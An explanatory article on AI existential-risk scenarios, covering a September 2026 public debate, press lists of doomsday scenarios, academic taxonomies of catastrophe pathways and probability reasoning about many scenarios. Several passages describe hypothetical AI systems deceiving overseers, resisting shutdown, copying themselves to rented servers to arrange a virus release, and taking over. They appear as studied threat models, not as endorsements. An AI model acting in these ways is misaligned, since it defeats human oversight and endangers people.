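# Robot apocalypse scenarios: what the number of possible AI catastrophes says about the risk

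## The claim, the scenarios and three separate questions

"Robot apocalypse" is a popular name for the idea that intelligent machines will one day wipe out humanity or rule over it. Researchers usually speak of existential risk from AI, and robots play a small part in what they write. They describe a wide range of possible disasters, including an engineered disease, a nuclear war that software helps to start, an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state. Some people take this range as a sign that nobody knows what the danger is supposed to be, while others take it as a sign that the danger is very large.

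### The public debate of September 2026

The subject reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years on the early training of models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low, as TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher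 resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) noted, but was worried about what self-improving systems might become.

Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Little in it was new to the field. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. But this one reached people who had never followed the subject. Forlini, a technology reporter, heard about it from a friend on the arts beat, who asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

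Neither post explained how AI would kill everyone, and Coxon later admitted that this part needed work: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." News outlets supplied lists of scenarios instead. Axios published one the day after the resignation, in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and another that week, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Scripps News followed with Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The Associated Press published its own list on September 23, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and Claims Journal ran, with headings, as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, reduced the stories to five in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI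 actually kill all humans?*. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarised them for Indian readers.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scribner | People turn powerful AI into a weapon; people lose control of it, perhaps after it has helped to build stronger versions of itself |
| Axios | AI helps people make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure; an autonomous system deceives its overseers and resists shutdown; AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow |
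| Claims Journal (Associated Press) | Nuclear winter; bioweapons; runaway AI; a takeover of the internet |
| Walsh | Something nobody can foresee; paper clips; engineered pandemics; nuclear miscalculation; social disruption through misinformation |

No two of these lists match, and their entries are not the same kind of thing. "Bioweapons" are a means of killing, while "runaway AI" is a reason killing might start, and a runaway system could use a bioweapon. Counting the entries therefore doesn't give the number of separate dangers. Scholars have tried to solve this problem with more careful classifications.

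### From robot uprisings to misalignment

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that we should expect them eventually to "take control". Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the idea from Butler and Turing through decades when academics wrote little about it and Hollywood made many films about it. They think the films have largely misrepresented the concern by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy humans. The usual picture is the red-eyed cyborg of *The Terminator*. Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2021 that this science-fiction idea was unlikely to come true in the coming decades, if ever. But the group regards giving machines decisions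 over life and death as an existential risk, according to an Agence France-Presse article in Prothom Alo, *Will AI really destroy humanity?*

Present concerns differ from the films in two ways. First, many of them involve no hostile machine. In the bioweapon scenario that the Associated Press took from RAND, an American policy research organisation, people plan and carry out the attack, and AI helps them design the pathogen. Second, where the AI system itself is the danger, it need not hate anyone. The usual term is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system told to make as many paper clips as possible ends up turning the Earth, people included, into paper clip factories. It does so without any grudge, because people are made of atoms it can use and are in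 its way.

Vold and Harris lay out the reasoning behind such stories step by step:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. People may be unable to control a system like that.
3. How capable a system is does not determine what it aims at, so a very capable one could have aims that conflict with human values. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
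4. Almost any aim makes certain intermediate goals useful, such as improving one's own abilities, and some of these goals work against human interests. (This is the instrumental convergence thesis.)

If all four steps hold, people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. This conclusion is modest, since it concerns only what is possible. It includes no probability, no date and no method, such as a virus or a missile. Someone can accept every step without having a particular disaster in mind, which is partly why researchers who are confident of the danger can be so poor at describing it.

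Walsh objects that the paper clip story confuses intelligence with power. He says factories need planning permission, neighbours would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a fair objection to a scenario in which the machine builds in the open. It is weaker against the rogue system in Scribner's account, which evades oversight and copies itself, and weaker still if people have already handed control to such systems. But it does apply to the second step of the argument, where "may be unable to control" covers many different situations.

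### Scenario, pathway and general claim

Much of the September argument repeated itself because people used the same words for different things, so this section defines three terms. A *scenario* is a particular story of how AI leads to disaster, with actors, steps and an ending. In one scenario, a company's research model copies itself to rented servers, earns money online, pays an unwitting laboratory to make a virus, and has couriers release it in a dozen cities. A *pathway* is a type of causal route that many scenarios can share. The scenario above follows the pathway "engineered disease", and so does a very different one in which a cult uses a chatbot to make and release a virus. The *general claim* is that AI will cause a catastrophe by some unspecified pathway.

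By these definitions, the first entry on Walsh's list, "We'll never know", is the general claim rather than a scenario, because it doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen.

An *existential catastrophe* can take any of three forms. The first is human extinction, for instance if one or more diseases kill everybody. The second is an irreversible collapse of civilisation that some people survive. Attacks on power, water and transport might cause a famine, for example, and the survivors might never manage to rebuild. The third is the permanent loss of human control over the future. Everyone might be alive and even comfortable, but AI systems would run the economy, the armies and the courts, and no vote, strike or revolt could change what those systems do. Scholars do not fully agree on the definition. Vold and Harris found almost no one who restricts the term to extinction, and some definitions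 also include suffering on an astronomical scale.

A disaster can be enormous and still fall short of all this. Such disasters are usually called global catastrophes. Vold and Harris, following Bostrom, distinguish them by how many people they affect, including future generations, and how severely. A large pandemic would normally count as a global catastrophe. The lists in the press mix the two categories. The internet takeover in the Associated Press article comes from a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a swarm of AI agents that could do billions of dollars in damage. That would not end humanity unless a good deal more went wrong afterwards. Nuclear war is harder to classify. According to Vold and Harris, experts think it is fairly unlikely to cause extinction, and that if it did, the cause would more likely be ruined land and scarce resources in the years after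 than the explosions themselves.

The same looseness affects the numbers. *P(doom)* informally means someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and published figures range from far below 10% to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* sorts these figures by the question each person was asked or chose to answer, and finds at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans and Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", so we can't tell from these figures which of them is more worried about extinction.

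### Two opposite reactions to a long list

Some people respond to the variety of scenarios by objecting that those who warn of disaster cannot say how it would happen. This objection was common well before Coxon. In 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Andrew Ng asked for a conversation about the realistic risks in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini could not see how the commonly listed dangers, apart from weapons, would lead to extinction, and argued in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk,” we need to clarify how it could happen* that "the burden of spelling it out is on those who claim it". In September 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments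 as "sci-fi" that helps the laboratories recruit.

People who ask for specifics may be asking for several different things. Forlini called Coxon's post vague mostly because it lacked evidence of misconduct inside the companies and proposals that a legislator could act on. A detailed story about a virus would not have supplied either of these.

Walsh describes, with some irritation, the standard reply when no one can give a specific scenario, which is that people cannot predict what a far greater intelligence would do, any more than a dog could imagine thermonuclear war. The reply has some merit, because a dog that cannot imagine the war is still in danger from it. But people could give the same reply whether or not the danger from AI was real, so it may explain why a scenario is missing but is not evidence of the danger.

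The opposite response is that, with so many possible disasters, one will surely happen. AI Impacts, a research group, sets out several disaster scenarios and observes that there are different arguments for each, so refuting one would seem to leave the others intact. Some of the most pessimistic researchers instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Developers must find a technical solution in time, the leading companies must recognise it and use it, rivals must not rush ahead, and governments must not wreck the effort.

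Both responses base a conclusion about probability on how long or untidy a list is. That conclusion doesn't follow without further steps. This is easier to see in an example with nothing at stake.

### Three questions, and a house

Take an old house with ten possible causes of fire: the wiring, the cooker, candles, a cigarette, the tumble dryer, a heater, the chimney, a phone battery, lightning, arson. Suppose each has a chance of 1 in 2,000 of starting a fire in any given year. (The figures are invented.)

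**How likely is one scenario?** Any one detailed scenario is very unlikely. The chance that the cooker starts a fire this year is 1 in 2,000. The chance that it does so on a Sunday in March, because a tea towel slid onto the hob while the owner was on the phone, is far smaller. The owner can understand the risk of fire without knowing which scenario will happen.

**How likely is a fire of some kind?** It is roughly ten times as likely as a fire from any one of the causes, so the chance is about 1 in 200 a year, or about 14% over thirty years. A modern house next door might have the same ten possible causes but be so well built that each has only a 1 in 2 million chance of starting a fire in a given year. Its total would be 1 in 200,000 a year. Counting the causes can't show which house is safer, because both have ten.

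**What should the owner do?** Neither figure is enough to decide this. A smoke alarm costs little and helps against nearly every cause of fire, so it makes sense even if the owner doesn't know which cause to expect. Rewiring costs thousands and deals with only one cause, so its value depends on how likely that cause is. An owner with a collapsing roof might accept the fire figures and still spend the money on the roof.

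People debating AI raise all three questions, often in the same paragraph. The RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in the command systems. That conclusion covers one pathway and doesn't change the risk from engineered disease. In a May 2025 article (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*), Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined three specific routes and judged extinction very hard to achieve by any of them, without ruling it out. That is closer to the general claim, but Vermeer was assessing whether AI *could* kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of whether it *will*.

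The comparison with the house is limited because insurers base their figures on records of many fires, and nobody has a record of existential catastrophes. Vold and Harris point out that claims about unprecedented events have to rest on theory and are hard to assess with ordinary risk analysis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

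That kind of uncertainty does not remove the third question. Axios observed that a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can simply mean that people don't know much about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would board an aircraft at those odds. A person can also reject the priority without disputing the probability. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons that exist now, which is the argument about the roof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander later debated related questions in essays that October and November.

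Even someone who gives the danger top priority needs to know something about the separate scenarios, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A deadlock on the front door keeps out an arsonist but traps the family when the dryer catches fire. The July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the same conflict in AI policy. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties may help against misuse, but it also gives more power to whoever holds them. If the feared disaster is a small group seizing control, spreading access more widely may be the better remedy.

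## Lists and classifications of AI catastrophe pathways

Researchers had been classifying AI catastrophes for more than a decade before the press published its lists in September 2026. In the press lists, a weapon and a motive can appear as separate dangers. Researchers usually avoid this by sorting every pathway by only one or two properties. But they have chosen different properties, such as who is to blame, how powerful the AI system is, how quickly the harm arrives and whether anyone intended it.

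### From eight boxes to several dozen scenarios

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies pathways by when an AI system becomes dangerous and why. This can happen before or after deployment, and there are four possible causes: deliberate action, a mistake, interference from the environment, or changes the system makes to itself. Together these give eight categories. Sabotage in the laboratory and hacking of the finished product, for example, are both deliberate but belong to different categories because one happens before deployment and the other after. The environmental causes include some exotic ones, such as a program picked up in a signal from aliens and a cosmic ray that flips the single bit keeping a system friendly.

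Yampolskiy thought the film plot, in which robots become self-aware and rebel, was probably the least likely path. He considered deliberate malice the most dangerous, because a person who builds a harmful system on purpose can put every other kind of fault into it. He acknowledged that most problems would fit more than one category, and that "before" and "after" mean little for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

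The researcher Kaj Sotala complained that most discussion of AI risk assumed a single story, in which a research group builds a general AI system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that this story had too many details to be likely. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore laid out the alternatives at each point in the story. Bostrom had written of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Sotala added the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.

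An AI system would need far less ability for that, and might only have to be very good at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might also strike early, despite poor odds, because a rival AI system could strike first if it waited. It might not have to escape, since its owners might release it to make money, or keep it confined and follow its advice because the advice had never been wrong. Sotala's papers from 2016 and 2017 had already described AI systems that gain the upper hand without improving themselves, or that do so slowly or as a group.

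In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sorted AI catastrophes mainly by how powerful the AI system is. They used eight levels, from present-day programs that do one kind of task up to "galactic AI", and crossed these with ten kinds of responsibility, including human error, terrorism, a badly chosen goal and a conflict between several AI systems. They put examples in about a third of the resulting 80 boxes. The grid helped them look for neglected dangers, such as terrorists who use a narrow biological program, or an AI system that takes over the world and then stops working.

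They listed several dozen scenarios and took the length of the list as a sign that more remained to be found. That is reasonable, because people who keep finding new scenarios probably haven't found them all. But the length of the list gives no reason to think that any scenario is likely, and the two left relative probabilities to future work.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, went back to a short list with four sources of danger:

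- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for instance with an engineered disease.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
- **Organisational risks:** a complicated organisation has an accident, as at Chernobyl.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues label the causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, which is very close to Yampolskiy's four. But Yampolskiy used "environmental" in 2015 for cosmic rays and alien signals, while Hendrycks and colleagues used it in 2023 for competitive pressure. They also warn that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with each other, which matters when adding up their probabilities.

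### Catastrophe by accumulation

These four classifications mostly sort risks by where the danger comes from. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts them by how the harm develops over time. In the *decisive* type, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

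An accumulative catastrophe develops in four steps. Something small goes wrong, such as a fault in one AI model. Connected systems pass the effects on. Feedback then makes the effects worse, for example when other programs build on the faulty output. Past some threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system.

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through refrigerators and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. Kasirzadeh argues that these could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe, although they are familiar from lists of AI's *social* harms, which people usually contrast with existential risk.

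*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares that day. The crash is good evidence that a system can spend years becoming fragile and then fail within minutes. But prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so it offers little support for the idea that such a collapse would be "irreversible".

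In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the University of Oxford philosopher Adam Bales splits the accumulative idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make each other much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. His argument does not start from the premises that sceptics find hardest to accept. He assumes that no one actor dominates the world at the outset, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paper clip maker.

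The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Frequent attacks could use up the capacity to respond, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people might be too well protected to notice the damage, and disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problem was. Bales sees three possible outcomes: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI systems, or a takeover by AI systems that a healthier society would have stopped. In the third, slow damage makes a sudden takeover easier, so one pathway can be both accumulative and decisive.

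Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as better defence against hackers, and claims only that the pathway is plausible enough to study. Bales compares this to the work of NASA engineers, who examine failures that will probably never happen.

### Intentions, dimensions and barriers

Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who respond to warnings of extinction with "But how?" The paper covers only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts scenarios into five categories by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system.

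Each category has an example scenario. In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and take over the economy, solar panels become more profitable than farms, and people starve. In the scenario about states, governments program drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line. The retaliation crosses further lines and triggers more retaliation, and no leader can call it off without looking weak.

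Critch and Tsimerman say that their five categories are exhaustive, and that a scenario that fits two of them goes in whichever comes first. Few other classifications are guaranteed to cover every scenario. This guarantee follows from logic, since a killing is either intended or not, and doesn't depend on any knowledge of AI. The same five categories would also cover every way in which wristwatches might kill everyone.

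Chin describes each risk by seven properties instead of assigning it to a single category: whether the harm is intended, whether the AI succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, whether humans or AI systems act, whether one agent or many are involved, whether causes lead to effects linearly, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect. Chin matches each property with suitable precautions, such as checks on customers where the harm is intentional. Chin applies the scheme to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

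Chin classes an attack with biological or similar weapons as harm that mostly stays with the people directly involved, which is implausible for a pandemic. Chin also says nanoweapons have similar properties but would arise by a very different pathway. Two risks can therefore look much alike in this scheme and still need separate explanations.

The most recent attempt, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 8, 2026), traces each pathway from its start, through the barriers that ought to stop it, to one of the three forms of existential catastrophe. The pathways start with misalignment, harmful use by people, organisational failure or competition.

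In one example of a misaligned system, six things go wrong: training doesn't give the system the intended goals, tests miss the problem, restrictions on its access don't hold, the people in charge let it operate anyway, attempts to stop it come too late, and the survivors can't recover. A barrier that works in time can stop this sequence, but barriers that depend on the same institutions or communications may fail together. Misuse follows a different sequence because the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

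Sienicki and Sienicki also write down how the endpoints relate to disasters:

P(existential) = P(disaster) × P(existential, given the disaster) + P(existential without a disaster)

The formula's first term covers a civilisation-scale disaster that turns out to be permanent. The second covers outcomes such as a peaceful, gradual handover of power that nobody can reverse. A list of disasters alone would leave out the second term. The formula is presented without numerical values.

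### How a few choices make hundreds of scenarios

Writers on AI have produced dozens of scenarios, but it is easy to produce hundreds. Someone could do it by planning each story as a different combination of answers to six questions, even with only a few possible answers to each.

| Question | Possible answers | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it off? | A state, a company, a small group, an AI system | 4 |
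| Is the harm intended? | Yes, no | 8 |
| By what means? | Disease, nuclear war, attacks on power and water, autonomous weapons, loss of livelihoods | 40 |
| How fast? | Weeks, years | 80 |
| How many AI systems? | One, many | 160 |
| How does it end? | Extinction, collapse, permanent loss of control | 480 |

Each question multiplies the total by its number of answers, so six easy questions give 480 outlines. Some make little sense, such as a nuclear exchange that goes on for years. But even if half the outlines are nonsense, one more yes-or-no question brings the remaining 240 back to 480. A writer can produce this many without special knowledge, even if AI is not especially dangerous.

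The published schemes grow in the same way. Sotala's table has five choices, which allow 96 combinations if the point at which an AI system turns on people is either high or low. Several options have subdivisions, and counting those instead raises the number to 648. Sotala wrote four of the combinations as stories. Chin's seven properties allow 192 combinations, and the paper describes six of them. Bales points out that one could divide the harm from disinformation into what is spread on Monday and what is spread on Tuesday, though this would not be useful.

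Most of the 480 outlines are variations on a few mechanisms. The first two questions have eight pairs of answers, and each pair appears in 60 outlines with different means, speeds, numbers of AI systems and endings. In 180 of the outlines, all cases of misuse, a state, a company or a small group intends the harm. In another 120, all cases of misalignment, an AI system sets off the disaster, either because it aims to kill people or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In the remaining 180, people set off a disaster they didn't intend, through an accident or because competition pushed them into taking the risk. Misuse, misalignment, accidents and competition are also the four mechanisms that Hendrycks and colleagues and Sienicki and Sienicki use.

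Grouping scenarios by mechanism is useful because it often shows what could have prevented the disaster. The precautions are nearly the same whether a cult designs a virus with one AI system or ten. Grouping by means, such as a virus, is better for other purposes. A laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop a virus whether a cult or a rogue AI system placed the order, even though the mechanisms differ.

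### One scenario in three classifications

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies own fleets of robots by 2029 that can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Governments feel threatened, and the companies' employees become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. When foreign spy drones approach one company's plant, the company destroys them and attacks the country that sent them. When its own government tries to bring it under control, the company responds with a cyberattack, and fighting breaks out between companies and governments around the world. Another company has secretly developed a lethal disease and a vaccine for its staff. In desperation, it releases the disease from drones and tries to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

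| Classification | Sorts by | Box for this story | Also in that box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who intends to kill | Killing by an institution | Mass killing by any other company, with any weapon |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the danger | Malicious use | A cult's bioterrorism; a government's propaganda and surveillance |
| Kasirzadeh | How harm develops over time | Accumulative, with some doubt | A collapse after years of unemployment, hacking and fake news |

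Only the first placement is straightforward, and the story was written for that category. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the story also fits well under "AI race", because rivalry drove the companies and governments into conflict. In Kasirzadeh's scheme, the years of growing hostility fit the accumulative type, but the disease might have killed most people even in a peaceful world, so it looks like a decisive event.

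The choice of category also affects which remedy comes to mind. Against malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, among other things, restricting access to the most dangerous AI models. That could keep such a model away from a cult, but it would do little about a company that builds its own. A reader who starts from Critch and Tsimerman's category would think first about whether any company should own a private army of robots.

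### What the lists establish, and how far they agree

A list can show that a pathway is possible, at least in the weak sense that its steps can be described without contradiction. That is enough to answer someone who believes every AI catastrophe requires a hostile machine. A list can also expose gaps in precautions. According to Chin, the leading laboratories typically test their models for abilities related to three of the six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and sudden loss of control. A laboratory whose models pass all those tests could still contribute to a gradual loss of control or to a war between rivals.

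No list of this kind shows how probable its entries are. Yampolskiy's grid gives bits flipped by cosmic rays or faulty hardware their own box, while sabotage, military robots and criminal software share one, yet he says it is statistically highly unlikely that a flipped bit would turn a friendly system unfriendly. Evidence for part of a pathway doesn't show how probable the whole pathway is either. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that failures can spread between power, communications and transport, but point out that this doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild.

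The lists converge on mechanisms. Misuse, loss of control and some kind of structural or systemic harm recur in most of the overviews that Chin compares, though Chin finds the categories "fairly subjective". The main change since 2015 concerns the economy. Yampolskiy mentioned technological unemployment as a mild danger, and ten years later Critch and Tsimerman described how the loss of economic power could lead to mass starvation. The lists agree less about which outcomes count as catastrophes. Turchin and Denkenberger include only extinction and the end of civilisation, so their list would exclude a comfortable population under permanent AI rule, which Sienicki and Sienicki would call an existential catastrophe.

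Some of the agreement comes from researchers drawing on each other's work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large review of earlier classifications, started from Yampolskiy's grid when classifying causes, partly because the grid was widely cited. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Hendrycks and colleagues, whose four categories closely resemble their own. Yampolskiy thanked Turchin for comments in 2015, and Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy for ideas in 2018. These connections make the agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had worked separately.

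## What probability theory says about one story and about many

Probability theory limits how the probability of one scenario can relate to the probability of the general claim, though it can't give any scenario a probability, and classifications don't either. Two of its rules are enough to test most of what people say about long lists of scenarios.

### Adding details and adding alternatives

The *conjunction rule* covers statements joined by "and". For any two statements A and B:

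P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term is a *conditional probability*, the probability of B if A is true. No probability is larger than 1, so P(A and B) can never be larger than P(A). Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

The scenario in which the research model arranges the release of a virus has four steps: the model copies itself to rented servers, it earns money online, a laboratory makes the virus, and couriers release it in a dozen cities. If, to use invented figures, the first step has a 10% chance and each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Adding the detail that the couriers think they are handing out perfume samples, with a 1 in 20 chance, lowers the probability to about 0.06%. Many readers would find the version with the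 perfume more convincing, a mistake that psychologists have studied in experiments.

But nobody is safer at 0.06% than at 1.25%, because the virus would be just as deadly if the couriers believed something else. When a very detailed scenario has a tiny probability, the detail is usually much of the reason.

The *union rule* covers alternatives joined by "or":

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

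The subtraction is there because the cases in which both things happen would otherwise count twice. For a longer list, the rule gives a floor and a ceiling:

highest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of all the probabilities

Adding a pathway can therefore never lower the total probability of catastrophe. It leaves the total unchanged if the new pathway is an old one under another name, or if it only ever happens when one of the others does.

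An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion requires all of several steps to hold, and *disjunctive* if any one of several alternatives is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, which has six conditions, as a conjunctive example and Nate Soares's as a disjunctive one. Both kinds of model are simplifications, because a real disaster might happen if A and B both hold, or if C holds on its own.

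Many arguments about AI have this mixed form. Suppose a rogue AI system could attack people with a disease, a cyberattack or a fleet of drones. These are alternatives, but all three require a rogue system to exist. Adding fifty more weapons to the list couldn't raise the total probability of an attack above the probability that such a system exists.

### Ten pathways at 1% each

Suppose a list has ten pathways and each has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. The union rule implies that the total chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, depending on how much the pathways overlap.

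If ten possible AI catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one depends on how they are related. If no two can happen together, the probabilities add up to 10%. If they are independent, so that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the ten always happen together, the chance is only 1%.

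Lists with a *common cause* fall between these cases. A common cause is a single condition that makes several pathways more likely together, such as developers losing control of a very capable AI system. The table includes two versions. In one, the common cause has a 10% chance of occurring, and if it occurs, each pathway has a 10% chance. In the other, the cause has a 2% chance, and each pathway then has a 50% chance. Each pathway's overall chance is 1% in both versions.

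| How the ten pathways relate | Chance of at least one | Chance after someone blocks one pathway |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% | 9% |
| Independent | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Common cause at 10%, then 10% each | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Common cause at 2%, then 50% each | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All happen together | 1% | 1% |

The right-hand column shows that a critic who rules out one pathway may reduce the total risk only slightly. With independent pathways, the total falls from 9.6% to 8.6%. With a 2% common cause, the change is too small to appear in the table, because if the common cause occurs, at least one of the nine remaining pathways, at 50% each, is almost certain to lead to catastrophe. Preventing the common cause would remove the whole 2%.

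The figures also assume that blocking one pathway leaves the other nine unchanged, which is doubtful if something intelligent is choosing among them. Suppose the ten independent pathways are methods of attack, and an AI system that finds one blocked succeeds with another half the time. Blocking one pathway then lowers the total only to about 9.1%. A terrorist could also switch methods. Accidents, such as a war started by a faulty missile warning system, are different because nothing is choosing among the pathways.

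AI Impacts observed that refuting one scenario would seem to leave the others intact. That depends on why the scenario fails. A cyberattack remains as likely as before if an AI system couldn't cause a pandemic because every DNA supplier screens its orders. But if the system wouldn't cause one because its developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, every pathway that starts with misalignment becomes less likely, though a cult could still misuse an obedient system. Critics of the general claim therefore do better to challenge a condition that many pathways share than to argue against each weapon separately.

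As with the two houses, lists of equal length can have very different total probabilities. If no two of the 480 outlines from the six questions can both happen, their probabilities add up to 48% at 0.1% each but only 0.48% at 0.001% each. Any single outline is very unlikely in both cases. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how likely the entries are, how much they overlap and which causes they share, as well as how many there are.

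### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

Two well-known bloggers debated almost this exact point in March 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first published on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. People living when the printing press was introduced didn't foresee the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or the writings of Lenin. Cowen therefore recommends responding to predictions of a high risk of extinction from AI with "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

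Cowen also argued that people who think about AI for a long time become gloomy because destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. A good future depends on many things fitting together in ways nobody can lay out in advance, whereas the case for disaster comes down to "boom!" He thought that people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the distant future, and that they mistake this pessimism for insight. He accepted that existential risk from AI was possible but called it a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

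Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell which argument Cowen was making, so he answered three possible ones, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

One candidate was that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. This argument depends on a record of similar cases. There is no such record for starships, and for AI, people can choose the record that suits them. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. By Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one and replaced it about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.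 Neither comparison is much use without an explanation of why it is the right one.

The next candidate was that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If someone lists a hundred possibilities and only one is "the aliens kill all humans", the risk seems to be 1%, and someone who thought of more possibilities could bring it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the entries need not be equally likely or equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than "the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years".

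The last was that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors reassured people that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between humans, although nobody had yet studied whether it did.

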